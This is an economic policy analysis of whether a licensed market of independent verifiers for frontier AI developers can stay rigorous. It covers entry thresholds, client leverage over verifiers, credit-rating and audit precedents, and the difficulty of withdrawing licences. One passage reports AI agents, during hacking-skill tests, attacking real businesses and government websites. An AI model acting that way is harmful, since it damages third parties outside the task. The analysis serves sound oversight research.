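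The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss measured this kind of effect in small American towns. For *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), they counted the doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated local markets. They had no figures for the firms' profits, so they estimated how large a town had to be to support one firm, then two, and so on. They called these sizes entry thresholds. Their estimates for tyre dealers were as follows.

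| Tyre dealers | Population needed | Population per dealer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 490 |
| 2 | 1,780 | 890 |
| 3 | 3,410 | 1,137 |
| 4 | 4,740 | 1,185 |
| 5 | 6,100 | 1,220 |

A town needed 3.6 times as many people to support two tyre dealers as to support one. It would have needed only twice as many if the second dealer had the same costs as the first and no effect on prices. Competition probably reduced the profit on each tyre, so each dealer had to sell more to cover its fixed costs. After the third dealer, the population needed per dealer hardly rose, which suggests that competition had already had most of its effect on prices.

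Nobody has estimated entry thresholds for AI verifiers, and buying an evaluation is much more complicated than buying a tyre. If the tyre dealers' ratio did apply to the worked example, two verifiers would need about seven developers in total, so the example's five would support only one. The plumbers' ratio is more hopeful, because two plumbers needed only slightly more than twice the population that one did. The arrival of a second plumber therefore seems to have had little effect on profits.

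The plumbers' result suggests a trade-off for a regulatory market. If competition on cost lowers fees, as Hadfield and Clark intend, the market can support fewer regulators than a simple division of clients implies. If fees don't fall, more regulators survive, but clients save less than competition was supposed to save them.

Bresnahan and Reiss's findings also help the case for regulatory markets in one respect, because two or three verifiers may be enough to get most of the benefit of price competition. But even a third verifier is hard to fund with only five clients.

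### When competition raises fixed costs

Besides the fixed costs it can't avoid, a verifier can choose to add more, by building better tests or hiring better people, in the hope of winning clients from its rivals. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, showed why this matters in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries such as salt and sugar, the main cost of entering is building a factory of efficient size. Technology largely determines that cost, so a larger country has room for more producers. Makers of breakfast cereal and soup also spend heavily on advertising, and they choose how much to spend. As their market grows, winning a larger share of it becomes more valuable, so the leaders advertise more and newcomers have to match them. The extra sales pay for more advertising instead of supporting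 more companies, and the market can stay concentrated however large it becomes. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended the argument to spending on research.

The same thing could happen in the worked example after fees double to $40 million. Five verifiers have one client each, and each makes a profit of $5 million. One of them doubles its fixed costs to $60 million to develop testing that is faster and less disruptive for developers. If this wins it two more clients, its profit rises to $45 million and two rivals close. The remaining two then have to spend as much or lose their clients too. Once fixed costs of $60 million are normal, a verifier needs two clients, so only two verifiers can survive. At $100 million it needs three, so only one can survive, and the higher fees meant to support competitors end up funding a monopoly, though a better one.

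This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's case for competition, because they want competition mainly to encourage investment in better methods. Even a method that only makes testing cheaper takes research, and the regulator pays for that research before it knows how many clients will use the result. The more of this investment a regulatory market attracts, the fewer regulators a few clients can support.

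Sutton's mechanism depends on clients moving to the verifier that spends more. Developers would move for a quicker test or less disruption to their engineers, but they have less reason to reward a verifier for being better at finding problems. If they mostly want a cheap certificate, verifiers won't race to outspend each other, and fixed costs could stay low enough for several to survive. Those verifiers would then have little commercial reason to get better at finding problems.

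Specialisation could also weaken the effect. In his later book, Sutton found that some industries with heavy research spending remain fragmented because their products serve different uses, so an advance in one does not take customers from the others. Verifiers might divide their market in the same way, by specialising in biology, cybersecurity or loss of control. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder, because one IVO must be responsible for the whole assessment, and specialists working as its subcontractors would depend on even fewer buyers.

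Spending has risen, as METR's commitments and the investment in Apollo and Vals AI show, but it is too early to call this the kind of race Sutton describes. Much of the money comes from donors, who are not choosing a verifier to satisfy a licensing rule, and a young field would need to spend more even without competition.

### Can't rich developers simply pay for more verifiers?

Frontier developers can afford to support a competitive market in verification. A fee of $20 million is about 0.03% of Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year. Even in an extravagant case, with five verifiers that each have fixed costs of $60 million and another $5 million for each of the five clients, the whole system costs $325 million a year. That is $65 million per developer, or about 0.1% of the same revenue.

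A developer under the FRONTIER Act has to hire only one IVO, and it has little reason to pay more than that IVO charges. Keeping a second or third verifier in business would benefit every developer and the public, but the developer that paid for it would bear the whole cost, so each would rather someone else did. Fees would therefore rise enough to support five verifiers only with a rule, a subsidy or a shortage of verifiers that lets them charge more.

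A shortage is quite possible because few people can do the work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was limited by a lack of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. She had earlier written on the Effective Altruism Forum that recruitment depended partly on fundraising because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. The two statements are consistent because verifiers and developers hire from the same small group of researchers, so part of any increase in fees will go into higher salaries for people who already do this work.

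In time, high pay should attract more people and persuade some to leave the developers, as Hadfield and Clark hope. Vals AI, a small company, nearly quadrupled its staff within a year, but investigating a frontier developer from the inside takes rarer skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some of her colleagues had spent the last few months on a single study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Five verifiers each doing such work for a different client would need five such teams.

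Developers could also hire more than one verifier each. In the worked example, each of the five developers could sign two $20 million contracts instead of one $40 million contract. The ten contracts would support five verifiers with two clients each. The developers would spend the same amount as before, and losing a client would cost a verifier half its income instead of all of it. OpenAI already works with both METR and Apollo, so the arrangement has a precedent. The drawback is that two teams would do much of the same work, although the second may find what the first missed. No verifier could have more than five clients however many contracts the developers signed, and because the FRONTIER Act would require only one IVO, a developer could cancel its second contract whenever it liked.

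## What power does a developer have over the verifier it pays?

Losing a client hurts a verifier far more than leaving hurts the developer. In the example with five developers that each pay $20 million a year, one verifier has two clients and breaks even. If one of them leaves, the remaining client contributes $15 million towards fixed costs of $30 million, so the verifier loses $15 million a year. The developer that left pays the same $20 million to the other verifier, whose profit rises from $15 million to $30 million.

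A developer can make evaluators cautious without threatening them, because both sides can work out that it might not let them back in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio what evaluators say to her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but evaluators who feel this way have an obvious reason not to say so publicly.

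### Price, access, publication and the threat to leave

A developer could use its position to demand a lower fee, but it has much more to gain from an earlier release or a more favorable report. Serving one client costs the verifier $5 million, so in the short run any fee above that is better than losing the client. But a developer with Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $15 million about every two hours. The verifier may also find an earlier release or a more favorable report easier to concede than a discount, because a shorter test saves it money.

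A verifier can examine only what the developer shows it. The developer decides when to hand over a model, whether to include a version without safeguards, and which records and employees to make available. The time allowed for testing also affects what the verifier finds. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears once in every 1,000 test runs, and a verifier can complete 200 runs a day. It has a 45% chance of seeing the behaviour in three days and a 98% chance in three weeks. A developer that allows only three days may therefore get a clean report without asking the verifier to omit anything.

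Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model, when they used to get weeks. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several outside groups the same access as internal safety staff. The request suggests that outsiders usually get less. Developers can have good reasons to refuse, since every outsider with deep access adds to the risk of a leak. This makes it hard for a verifier to tell whether a refusal is a security precaution or an attempt to hide something.

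The letter also urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control over their reports. METR lacked that control at least once. It disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text, a condition it said did not apply to the other reports on its website. METR takes no fees from developers, but OpenAI had influence because METR needed its confidential information for the evaluation. A verifier funded by donors instead of fees will still depend on developers for access.

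A developer can back up every other demand by threatening to leave, and its departure may harm the verifier beyond the lost fee. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), in *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks*, studied local offices of leading accounting firms that lost a major client. Over the next two years, those offices lost more of their other clients in the same industry. A frontier verifier's clients may all be in one industry, and the rest would soon hear that one had left. If a second client followed, a verifier with three clients would go from a profit of $15 million to a loss of $15 million.

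### What does a legal duty change?

At present, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can skip the evaluation, but the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to have one. Whether that requirement strengthens the verifier's position depends on how many verifiers are licensed.

A sole licensed verifier would have all five developers as clients and make a $45 million profit. If one developer refused its terms, the verifier would still make $30 million, while the developer would be breaking the law. The verifier could insist on three weeks of testing. It could also charge far more than the work cost, which is one reason Hadfield and Clark want competition.

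Once a second verifier is licensed, the developer can threaten to switch. If one verifier insists on three weeks for its review and the other accepts one week, the developer can choose the second. Each additional verifier makes the threat more believable, because at least one is then more likely to have staff available and accept the developer's terms.

More rival verifiers also make opinion shopping easier, or choosing a verifier for the result it is likely to give. Suppose each verifier has a 20% chance of judging a borderline model safe enough. The table gives the chance that at least one would approve it, if they judge independently and fees are high enough to keep them all in business.

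| Licensed verifiers | Clients of each | Income a verifier loses if one client leaves | Chance that at least one approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a fifth | 20% |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | a third or a half | 36% |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | a half or all | 49% |
| 5 | 1 each | all | 67% |

Every verifier in this example gives its honest opinion. The developer gets approval by finding one that happens to agree with it, perhaps after studying earlier reports or running each verifier's published tests itself. Real verifiers would probably agree with one another more often than the table assumes, because they share methods and recruit from the same small group of people, so the chance of approval would rise more slowly as verifiers were added. Connecticut's pilot scheme, described by AI Frontiers, lets the state approve up to five IVOs.

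Switching verifiers also burdens the developer, whose engineers must spend time helping the new one learn how the company works. A switch straight after a critical report would also look suspicious, because under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would already have that report. The developer's pressure on an IVO would therefore be most useful earlier, while the IVO was still planning its tests or drafting its conclusions and the government had no report to read.

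A legal duty to hire a verifier may also change what developers want from one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Such a client has no reason to pay extra for a thorough verifier. Bauer-Kahan also worries about testing done for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both could be right if the law specified how thorough a test must be, but regulatory markets deliberately leave much of that detail to private regulators.

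### Why does it help to have many clients?

Accountants have long faced the same problem, because companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, offered a reason why a large auditor might still resist a client. An auditor spends much of its first year learning a new client's business. It can then do the work more cheaply than a newcomer and charge more than its continuing costs. It loses this surplus if the client leaves, so the client has some power over it.

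But the auditor earns a similar surplus from its other clients, and it could lose them too if they found out that it had hidden one company's problems. Their business therefore works like a security deposit against cheating. The deposit grows with the number of clients, so DeAngelo expected larger auditors to be more independent.

A simplified version of the argument shows how much the number matters. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients of equal value, and one will leave unless it gets a clean report that it doesn't deserve. If the auditor refuses, it keeps *n* − 1 clients. If it agrees, it keeps all *n* unless someone discovers the favour, which has probability *p* and would cost it every client. On average it would keep (1 − *p*) × *n* clients. Refusing is the better choice when

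*n* − 1 > (1 − *p*) × *n*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/*n*

| Clients | Chance of discovery above which the auditor should refuse |
|---|---|
| 190 | about 0.5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | refusing is never better |

An auditing organisation with 190 medical-device clients should refuse a client's improper request even if it has only a 1% chance of getting caught for agreeing, while a verifier with two AI developers as clients should refuse only if it is more likely than not to get caught.

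The table understates a developer's power over a verifier that needs both its clients to break even. Refusing a favour would lose it a client and force it to close, while agreeing would force it to close only if someone exposed the favour. The risk of losing the other client's business no longer gives it a reason to refuse, because refusing would lose that business too.

DeAngelo's argument also assumes that the remaining clients would abandon a discredited auditor. Companies have reason to leave because investors stop trusting the accounts it signs. But a developer that wants a certificate only to satisfy the law can stay with a discredited verifier for as long as the certificate is valid, and might even prefer one. The government would then have to punish the verifier by withdrawing its licence.

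A verifier can get some of this protection from clients outside AI. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty places staff inside Anthropic, serves companies in many industries. Even a $20 million contract would be a tiny part of Accenture's income, and a scandal could cost it far more in business from other clients. But a large consultancy may also hope to sell the developer other services, so displeasing the developer may cost it more than the verification fee.

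### Did large clients get kinder credit ratings?

Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer some of the best evidence on judgements paid for by the party being judged. Since the 1970s, issuers (the companies that sell the debt) have paid for most ratings. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the market. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the industry's mistakes.

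The nearest parallel to frontier AI is structured debt, in which a bank pools many loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A few large issuers deal repeatedly with the same credit rating agencies, and any issuer can switch to another agency. In *Structured debt ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) examined 672 deals issued between 1999 and 2011, mostly in Europe. Because several agencies often rated the same deal, the sample contained 1,404 deal-agency pairs.

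Issuers divide each deal into tranches, slices with different levels of risk and separate ratings. Efing and Hau converted each tranche's rating into the extra interest investors typically demanded for that rating, then averaged these figures, weighted by tranche size, to get one score for the deal. To measure the issuer's business relationship with a rating agency, they added up the debt the issuer had sold with that agency's ratings in the 12 months around the deal.

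They then asked whether an agency gave better ratings to issuers that brought it more business. They controlled for how many of the underlying loans were behind on payments nine months later, and for guarantees and other investor protections. They also compared how different agencies treated the same issuer, so large banks' better management or reputation alone could not explain the result. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch over the period.

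All three rating agencies favoured their important clients. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business, or roughly fourfold, was associated with a 41% better score. For an average deal, the ratings implied about 0.06 percentage points of extra interest instead of 0.10. The advantage was larger for complicated deals with many tranches and those made during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006.

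The study cannot show that issuers demanded these favours. The 12-month period included the six months after the deal, so an issuer may instead have noticed which agency was generous and then sent it more business. That would be opinion shopping rather than pressure on an existing supplier, but investors would get an inflated rating either way. The U.S. Justice Department found signs of commercial influence inside S&P, including a 2004 memorandum that gave client-relationship managers a role in discussing rating criteria.

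Investors seem to have suspected that large issuers got special treatment. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), cited by Efing and Hau, found that investors demanded higher interest on mortgage-backed securities from issuers with a large market share. That would make sense if investors trusted those issuers' ratings less, but it is indirect evidence of leniency because it comes from prices rather than from comparing ratings with the quality of the loans.

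The complexity of structured debt made it easier for rating agencies to favour issuers with generous ratings, because outsiders found such ratings harder to spot and careful analysis cost the agencies more. Similarly, a verifier of frontier models saves on testing if it relaxes its standards, and very few people outside the developer could show that it had.

### What happened when a third agency grew?

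Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until Fitch began to expand in the 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to test the effect of competition, tracking how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as Fitch's share of ratings in each industry grew.

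As competition from Fitch increased, the two established credit rating agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults. Companies that S&P rated "speculative", its riskier group, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

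Becker and Milbourn doubt that opinion shopping explains these results, because issuers of corporate bonds could hardly avoid the established agencies. Moody's and S&P rated virtually all such bonds, using public accounts if an issuer refused to pay. More likely, competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which gave it less reason to protect that reputation. As in DeAngelo's argument, a firm behaves well because it has profitable business to lose.

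Verifiers could also be subject to opinion shopping. Rating agencies needed private information about the loans behind structured debt, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding that information. An AI developer has the same option, because nobody can assess its internal models and safeguards from public documents alone. A verifier it rejected could not publish its own assessment, whereas Moody's could rate a corporate bond without being hired.

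Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the findings on corporate bonds. They used the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share, but accounted for unobserved differences between industries in another way, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also adjusted for lasting differences between industries, and had checked that Fitch did not just expand where borrowing was growing. The dispute is therefore over whether some other feature of the industries Fitch entered explains the pattern Becker and Milbourn found.

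International evidence supports the more worrying view. HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023) describes research by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues on companies in many countries. They found that the global credit rating agencies gave more inflated ratings after their market power declined.

Competition has also improved ratings in at least one market. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance company ratings, which became more informative after S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. A second rater may therefore help even if a third does harm, and Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best with modest competition. This suggests that a government should be cautious about assuming that a third or fourth verifier would improve assessments, because the extra competitor could lower fees and still make the assessments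 worse.

### Why didn't auditors favour their largest clients?

Research on accountants is more encouraging. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does size matter?*, tested whether the Big Five accounting firms went easier on clients that mattered more to them. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but the local office that signs a report may depend heavily on one. Reynolds and Francis therefore measured each client's size relative to the office that audited it.

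Reynolds and Francis found no evidence that audit offices reported more favourably on their larger clients. If anything, auditors were more conservative with them, which Reynolds and Francis linked to the greater risk of lawsuits. Investors who lose money when a large company fails have good reason to sue its auditor. Later studies that measured client importance in other ways have had mixed results.

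These results show that dependence on a client doesn't always make an auditor lenient. The local offices may have stayed strict because their firms had a lot of other business to lose (DeAngelo's deposit) and faced costly lawsuits if they missed something. A frontier verifier would have few other clients, and the immunity in the FRONTIER Act would remove most of the legal pressure that seems to have kept accountants careful.

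An average can also hide a disastrous exception. Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the failure of Enron, a major client of its Houston office, despite having a great deal of other business to protect. With catastrophic AI risks, a single bad judgement could matter more than hundreds of sound ones.

Verifiers might become more careful if people other than developers relied on their reports. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded a non-profit institute to promote independent AI audits, told Fortune that large businesses may demand audits before they buy AI models, and that insurers and investors could demand them too (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). A verifier known for lenient reports would then be less useful to a developer, because its certificate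 would not reassure those customers.

This would restore part of DeAngelo's mechanism, since a verifier's reputation would again affect its income. But business customers care most that a model is reliable and safe for their own use. They would have less reason to pay for reassurance that the model couldn't help a stranger build a biological weapon. The reputation that wins a verifier work might therefore be weak evidence of its ability to prevent a catastrophe.

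### Can a licence hold quality fixed?

Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent the kind of leniency found in credit ratings, but this works only if the government can recognise a regulator that falls short.

Catastrophes are too rare to quickly reveal that a verifier is lenient. Suppose two verifiers have two clients each. Each of the careful verifier's clients has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the lenient verifier's clients has a 3% chance. The lenient verifier still has a 74% chance of a clean record after five years and a 54% chance after ten, while the careful verifier has a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe in the first five years. A government that judged verifiers by whether their clients had caused catastrophes could therefore punish the careful one.

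Credit rating agencies had a similar advantage, even though defaults are much more common than AI catastrophes. Clark and Hadfield note that a bond issue from Orange County, California, had the highest possible rating a few months before the county filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Enron also kept a high rating until it failed in 2001. An agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before its final repayment is due, and for much of that time nobody knows whether the rating was right.

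Faster feedback may explain why competition works better in some other markets for opinions. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found positive effects from competition among equity analysts, who forecast companies' results and share prices. Analysts make short-term predictions, so clients soon learn who was right. Their pay also comes, at least indirectly, from the investors who use their recommendations rather than from the companies they assess.

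A government could look for warning signs that appear more often than catastrophes. In 2026, for example, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked real businesses and government websites. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents, and officials could compare the records of different verifiers' clients. But these counts would depend partly on how honestly each developer reported. A thorough verifier might also look worse than a lenient one because it uncovered more incidents.

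Clark and Hadfield point out that rival verifiers have a motive to expose a competitor that cheats. But most of the evidence they would need would be confidential information belonging to the competitor's client. Accusing the competitor would also mean accusing the developer it had approved, and with only five developers, the accuser would risk offending a fifth of its potential market. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would make criticism easier and less dependent on leaks.

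The government could also examine a verifier's methods directly. Clark and Hadfield suggest stress tests, in which officials try to break through the protections that a private regulator has approved. In the medical-device programme, government representatives attend some audits to check that the auditor does the job properly. Officials overseeing AI verifiers could hide known flaws in a test model and count how many each verifier finds. This would give them a result within weeks, but only for the kinds of flaw they thought to include.

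Such checks work only if someone carries them out. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some safety certification on its behalf. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government investigation that found an FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 such people had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. An earlier investigation identified 45 cases between 2005 and 2008 in which FAA checks had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. Outside verifiers would not work for the companies they check, as these employees did, but the government would have the same job of overseeing them.

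Verifiers are easier to supervise in a small AI market. With five developers and two or three verifiers, government officials could attend every major assessment, which would be impossible with hundreds of companies. But they would need enough expertise to notice when a verifier had chosen an easy test or accepted a weak explanation. The people best able to do that already work for the developers and verifiers, so the government would have to hire some of them away.

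## Can a government withdraw a licence when there are only two or three verifiers?

If officials catch a verifier approving a model it should have failed, the strongest penalty they can impose is to withdraw its licence. Hadfield and Clark rely on that threat to make leniency unprofitable. They say the threat is realistic only if the market is large enough for several verifiers and clients can switch between them fairly easily. A frontier developer whose verifier loses its licence may find only one or two others, and those may already be busy.

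A verifier is more likely to grant improper requests if it doubts that the government will withdraw its licence. On financial grounds, a verifier with three equal clients should refuse such a request from one of them if agreeing carries more than a 33% risk of losing all three. Suppose officials have an even chance of discovering the favour. The risk is 45% if they would then withdraw the licence nine times out of ten, so the verifier should refuse. It falls to 20% if they would do so only four times out of ten, and the verifier should then agree.

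In a large market, the threat of withdrawal can work even if the government rarely carries it out. An auditing organisation with 190 clients should refuse once the risk of losing its licence passes about 0.5%. With the same 50% chance of discovery, officials who withdrew the licence in just one of every 50 proven cases would create a sufficient risk of 1%. The government therefore has to be more willing to withdraw licences in a small market, even though it has better reasons not to.

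### Who would take over the clients?

When a verifier loses its licence, other verifiers must take on its clients, who still need assessments. The table compares the medical-device audit programme with the five developers in the worked example.

| Licensed verifiers | Clients of each | Who loses the licence | Extra clients for those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | about 190 | any one of them | 8% |
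| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | one with two clients | 67% |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | the one with three clients | 150% |
| 1 | 5 | the only one | nobody is left |

A verifier can handle 8% more work with some overtime and a few new staff. It would have to more than double in size to handle 150% more, and the field has very few specialists. It could recruit people from the verifier that closed, but developers would be bidding for them too. It would also have to learn how each new client works. A slow handover could easily use up the six months that the FRONTIER Act would allow between reports.

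Conflicts of interest narrow the choice of verifiers further. A verifier shouldn't judge safeguards it helped to design, and some likely candidates also do work for developers. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse models during training to help debug them. Goodfire will publish its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Strict conflict rules might prevent Goodfire from later verifying the models it helped to debug. Apollo Research could have a similar problem with any developer that buys its monitoring tools.

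Suppose each verifier has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. If two verifiers are left, there is a 9% chance that both are disqualified from assessing a given developer. If only one is left and three developers need it, there is a 66% chance that at least one developer can't use it. The government would then have to waive its conflict rules, let that developer go without an assessment, or stop it from releasing models because of something its verifier did.

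The collective penalty in Ball's voluntary scheme would make withdrawing a licence even harder. If one regulator served three of the five developers, withdrawing its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The regulator would know that officials expected fierce lobbying from companies that had done nothing wrong.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

American prosecutors have faced this choice with accounting firms. In 2002 they charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice in the Enron affair. Its clients left and it closed, without officials having to revoke its licence. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in May 2005, too late to save the business.

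Andersen's former clients found new auditors, so the market survived the loss of one of its five large firms. But the four that remained were now very hard to do without. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the Government Accountability Office, found that they audited over 78% of American public companies, or 99% when weighted by company sales.

In August 2005, three years after Andersen closed, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that KPMG, one of the four remaining big audit firms, had admitted to criminal wrongdoing. Over six years, KPMG had helped wealthy clients claim more than $11 billion of false tax losses and had earned at least $115 million in fees. Prosecutors charged it with conspiracy but agreed to defer the case if it paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and met other strict conditions. KPMG complied, and the court dismissed the charge in January 2007,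 as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

A conviction would have barred KPMG from working for public companies, according to Accounting Today, so prosecuting the firm would have been much like withdrawing its licence. Douglas Tween, who had recently left the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Compliance Week that a deferred prosecution was "KPMG's only hope to survive as a viable business". The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution* also compared KPMG with Andersen, noting that the deal might save KPMG from losing clients as Andersen had.

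Prosecutors might have settled with KPMG even if there had been ten large accounting firms, so it is hard to know how much the shortage of auditors influenced the decision. The Department of Justice valued such agreements because they secured admissions, reforms and help with continuing investigations. KPMG's offence also concerned tax advice, not audits, and a statement from the American securities regulator, the SEC (2005), noted the firm's assurance that it had stopped selling services of that type.

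But closing KPMG would have left many large companies with very little choice of auditor. Even with all four firms in business, 82% of the large companies that GAO surveyed for a 2008 report said they had three or fewer firms to choose from. About 60% thought there was too little competition. In 2003, some large companies had told GAO they worried that the independence rules would leave them few alternatives if they changed auditors. Under those rules, a KPMG client that bought consulting from two of the other three firms might have had only one possible replacement.

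A market for frontier verification could start with fewer firms than accounting had when KPMG got into trouble. The government would then face this dilemma the first time a verifier misbehaved.

### How the rating agencies kept their official status

Withdrawing official status is harder still when other rules depend on it. In 1973 the SEC linked the capital that securities brokers must hold to ratings from a short list of recognised agencies. Regulators of banks, insurers and pension funds then began to rely on the same list. An issuer that wanted to sell bonds to these investors needed a rating from a recognised agency, regardless of how good the agency's judgement was.

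The recognised agencies had given their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. A congressional inquiry blamed them heavily for the crisis, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch kept their official status. In 2010 Congress created an office within the SEC to review every recognised agency each year. Clark and Hadfield point out that its public reports don't name agencies that have broken the rules, and that the office can't bring enforcement cases itself.

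They conclude that so many regulations and financial contracts relied on the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's status was not credible. Ten agencies were recognised by the time they wrote, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market. A government can therefore license plenty of verifiers and still be unable to do without one of them. It needs to know how many could start verifying a frontier developer at short notice.

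Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and business customers will demand AI audits. The agencies' experience suggests a drawback, because this demand would also spread reliance on a verifier's certificates. If an insurance policy required a certificate from one named verifier, withdrawing that verifier's licence could leave a developer without insurance as well as without an assessment. Contracts could reduce this danger by accepting a certificate from any licensed verifier and giving developers time to replace one that becomes invalid.

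### When Europe raised its standards for certifiers

The European Union tightened its standards for private certifiers and soon ran short of certifiers. Makers of all but the simplest medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", a certifier that a national government has approved. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that a manufacturer had filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU responded with a stricter law that required every certifier to apply for approval again.

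When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had approval under them, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices they were already selling. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications, and the certifiers had issued about 2,000 certificates. Most of the old certificates would have expired by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they used every day. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

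A shortage of certifiers caused only part of the delay. The new law also required more evidence about each device, and many manufacturers applied late. Still, the EU found that it could not enforce both the stricter standards and the original timetable, so it kept the standards and gave manufacturers more time.

An extension would be riskier for AI. Doctors had used most of the older devices for years, so regulators had some evidence of how safe they were. A frontier developer may release a new model every few months, and an extension could cover a model that nobody outside the company had tested properly.

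The number of approved certifiers in Europe had recovered to about 50 by 2025, which suggests that a shortage can end on its own when there is enough work. But those certifiers served thousands of manufacturers. Five developers could not attract dozens of new verifiers, and a government that withdrew one verifier's licence might wait a long time for a replacement.

### When one mistake affects several developers

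A verifier usually tests its clients with the same methods, staff and software, so one mistake can spoil the results for all of them. In 2026 an error by the testing company Irregular contributed to security incidents at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure (Bloomberg, *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*).

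Suppose there are five developers, and every verifier has a 5% chance each year of making an error that invalidates all its assessments. An average of 0.25 developers are affected each year, however the developers divide themselves among verifiers. But the division changes how often errors happen and how many developers each one affects.

| Verifiers | Chance of at least one such error in a year | Developers affected by one error |
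|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | all 5 |
| 2 | about 10% | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 23% | 1 |

A single verifier rarely makes serious errors, but each error leaves the government without a sound assessment of any frontier developer. The government may also take longer to notice the problem, because it has no unaffected report to compare with the faulty ones. Five verifiers would together make errors more often, but each error would leave most developers' assessments intact, provided that the verifiers worked independently. If all five used the same free testing software, a flaw in it could mislead them all.

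Shared failure also makes it harder to withdraw a licence. A verifier that serves most of the industry can do the most damage, but the other verifiers are also least able to take on its clients. If the failure came from an honest mistake, closing the verifier may do less good than making it fix its procedures and repeat the affected tests.

The verifier needs good records to know which tests to repeat. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, urges clients to make sure that an evaluator can tell them months later whether a faulty configuration affected their results. It compares the necessary records to those engineers keep when they change software: which version ran, how they set it up, who approved it and what changed. Such records would also save time for any verifier that had to take over the work.

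### Would smaller penalties be more believable?

A government reluctant to close a verifier could start with a warning and move on to lesser penalties such as fines, an outside monitor or a partial suspension. KPMG's settlement combined several of these. KPMG paid $456 million, about four times the lowest estimate of its earnings from the tax shelters, and its audit clients did not have to find a new firm.

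Fines work less well on a small verifier. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client whose fees contribute $15 million a year to the verifier's fixed costs, and officials catch one lenient report in ten. The fine would have to exceed $150 million to make leniency unprofitable on average. A verifier with three clients has an income of only $60 million a year, so the fine would close it, and the government would lose a verifier just as if it had withdrawn the licence. A smaller fine might not deter anyone, particularly if a rich developer quietly covered it through a higher fee the next year.

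Penalties for individuals avoid some of these problems. Alongside the settlement with KPMG, prosecutors charged nine people, including six former partners and the firm's former deputy chairman, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). A licensing authority could ban the people who approved a dishonest report from working for any verifier while letting their colleagues keep working. The authority would lose a few experts instead of a whole organisation, and the people approving reports would have more to fear than a fine on their employer.

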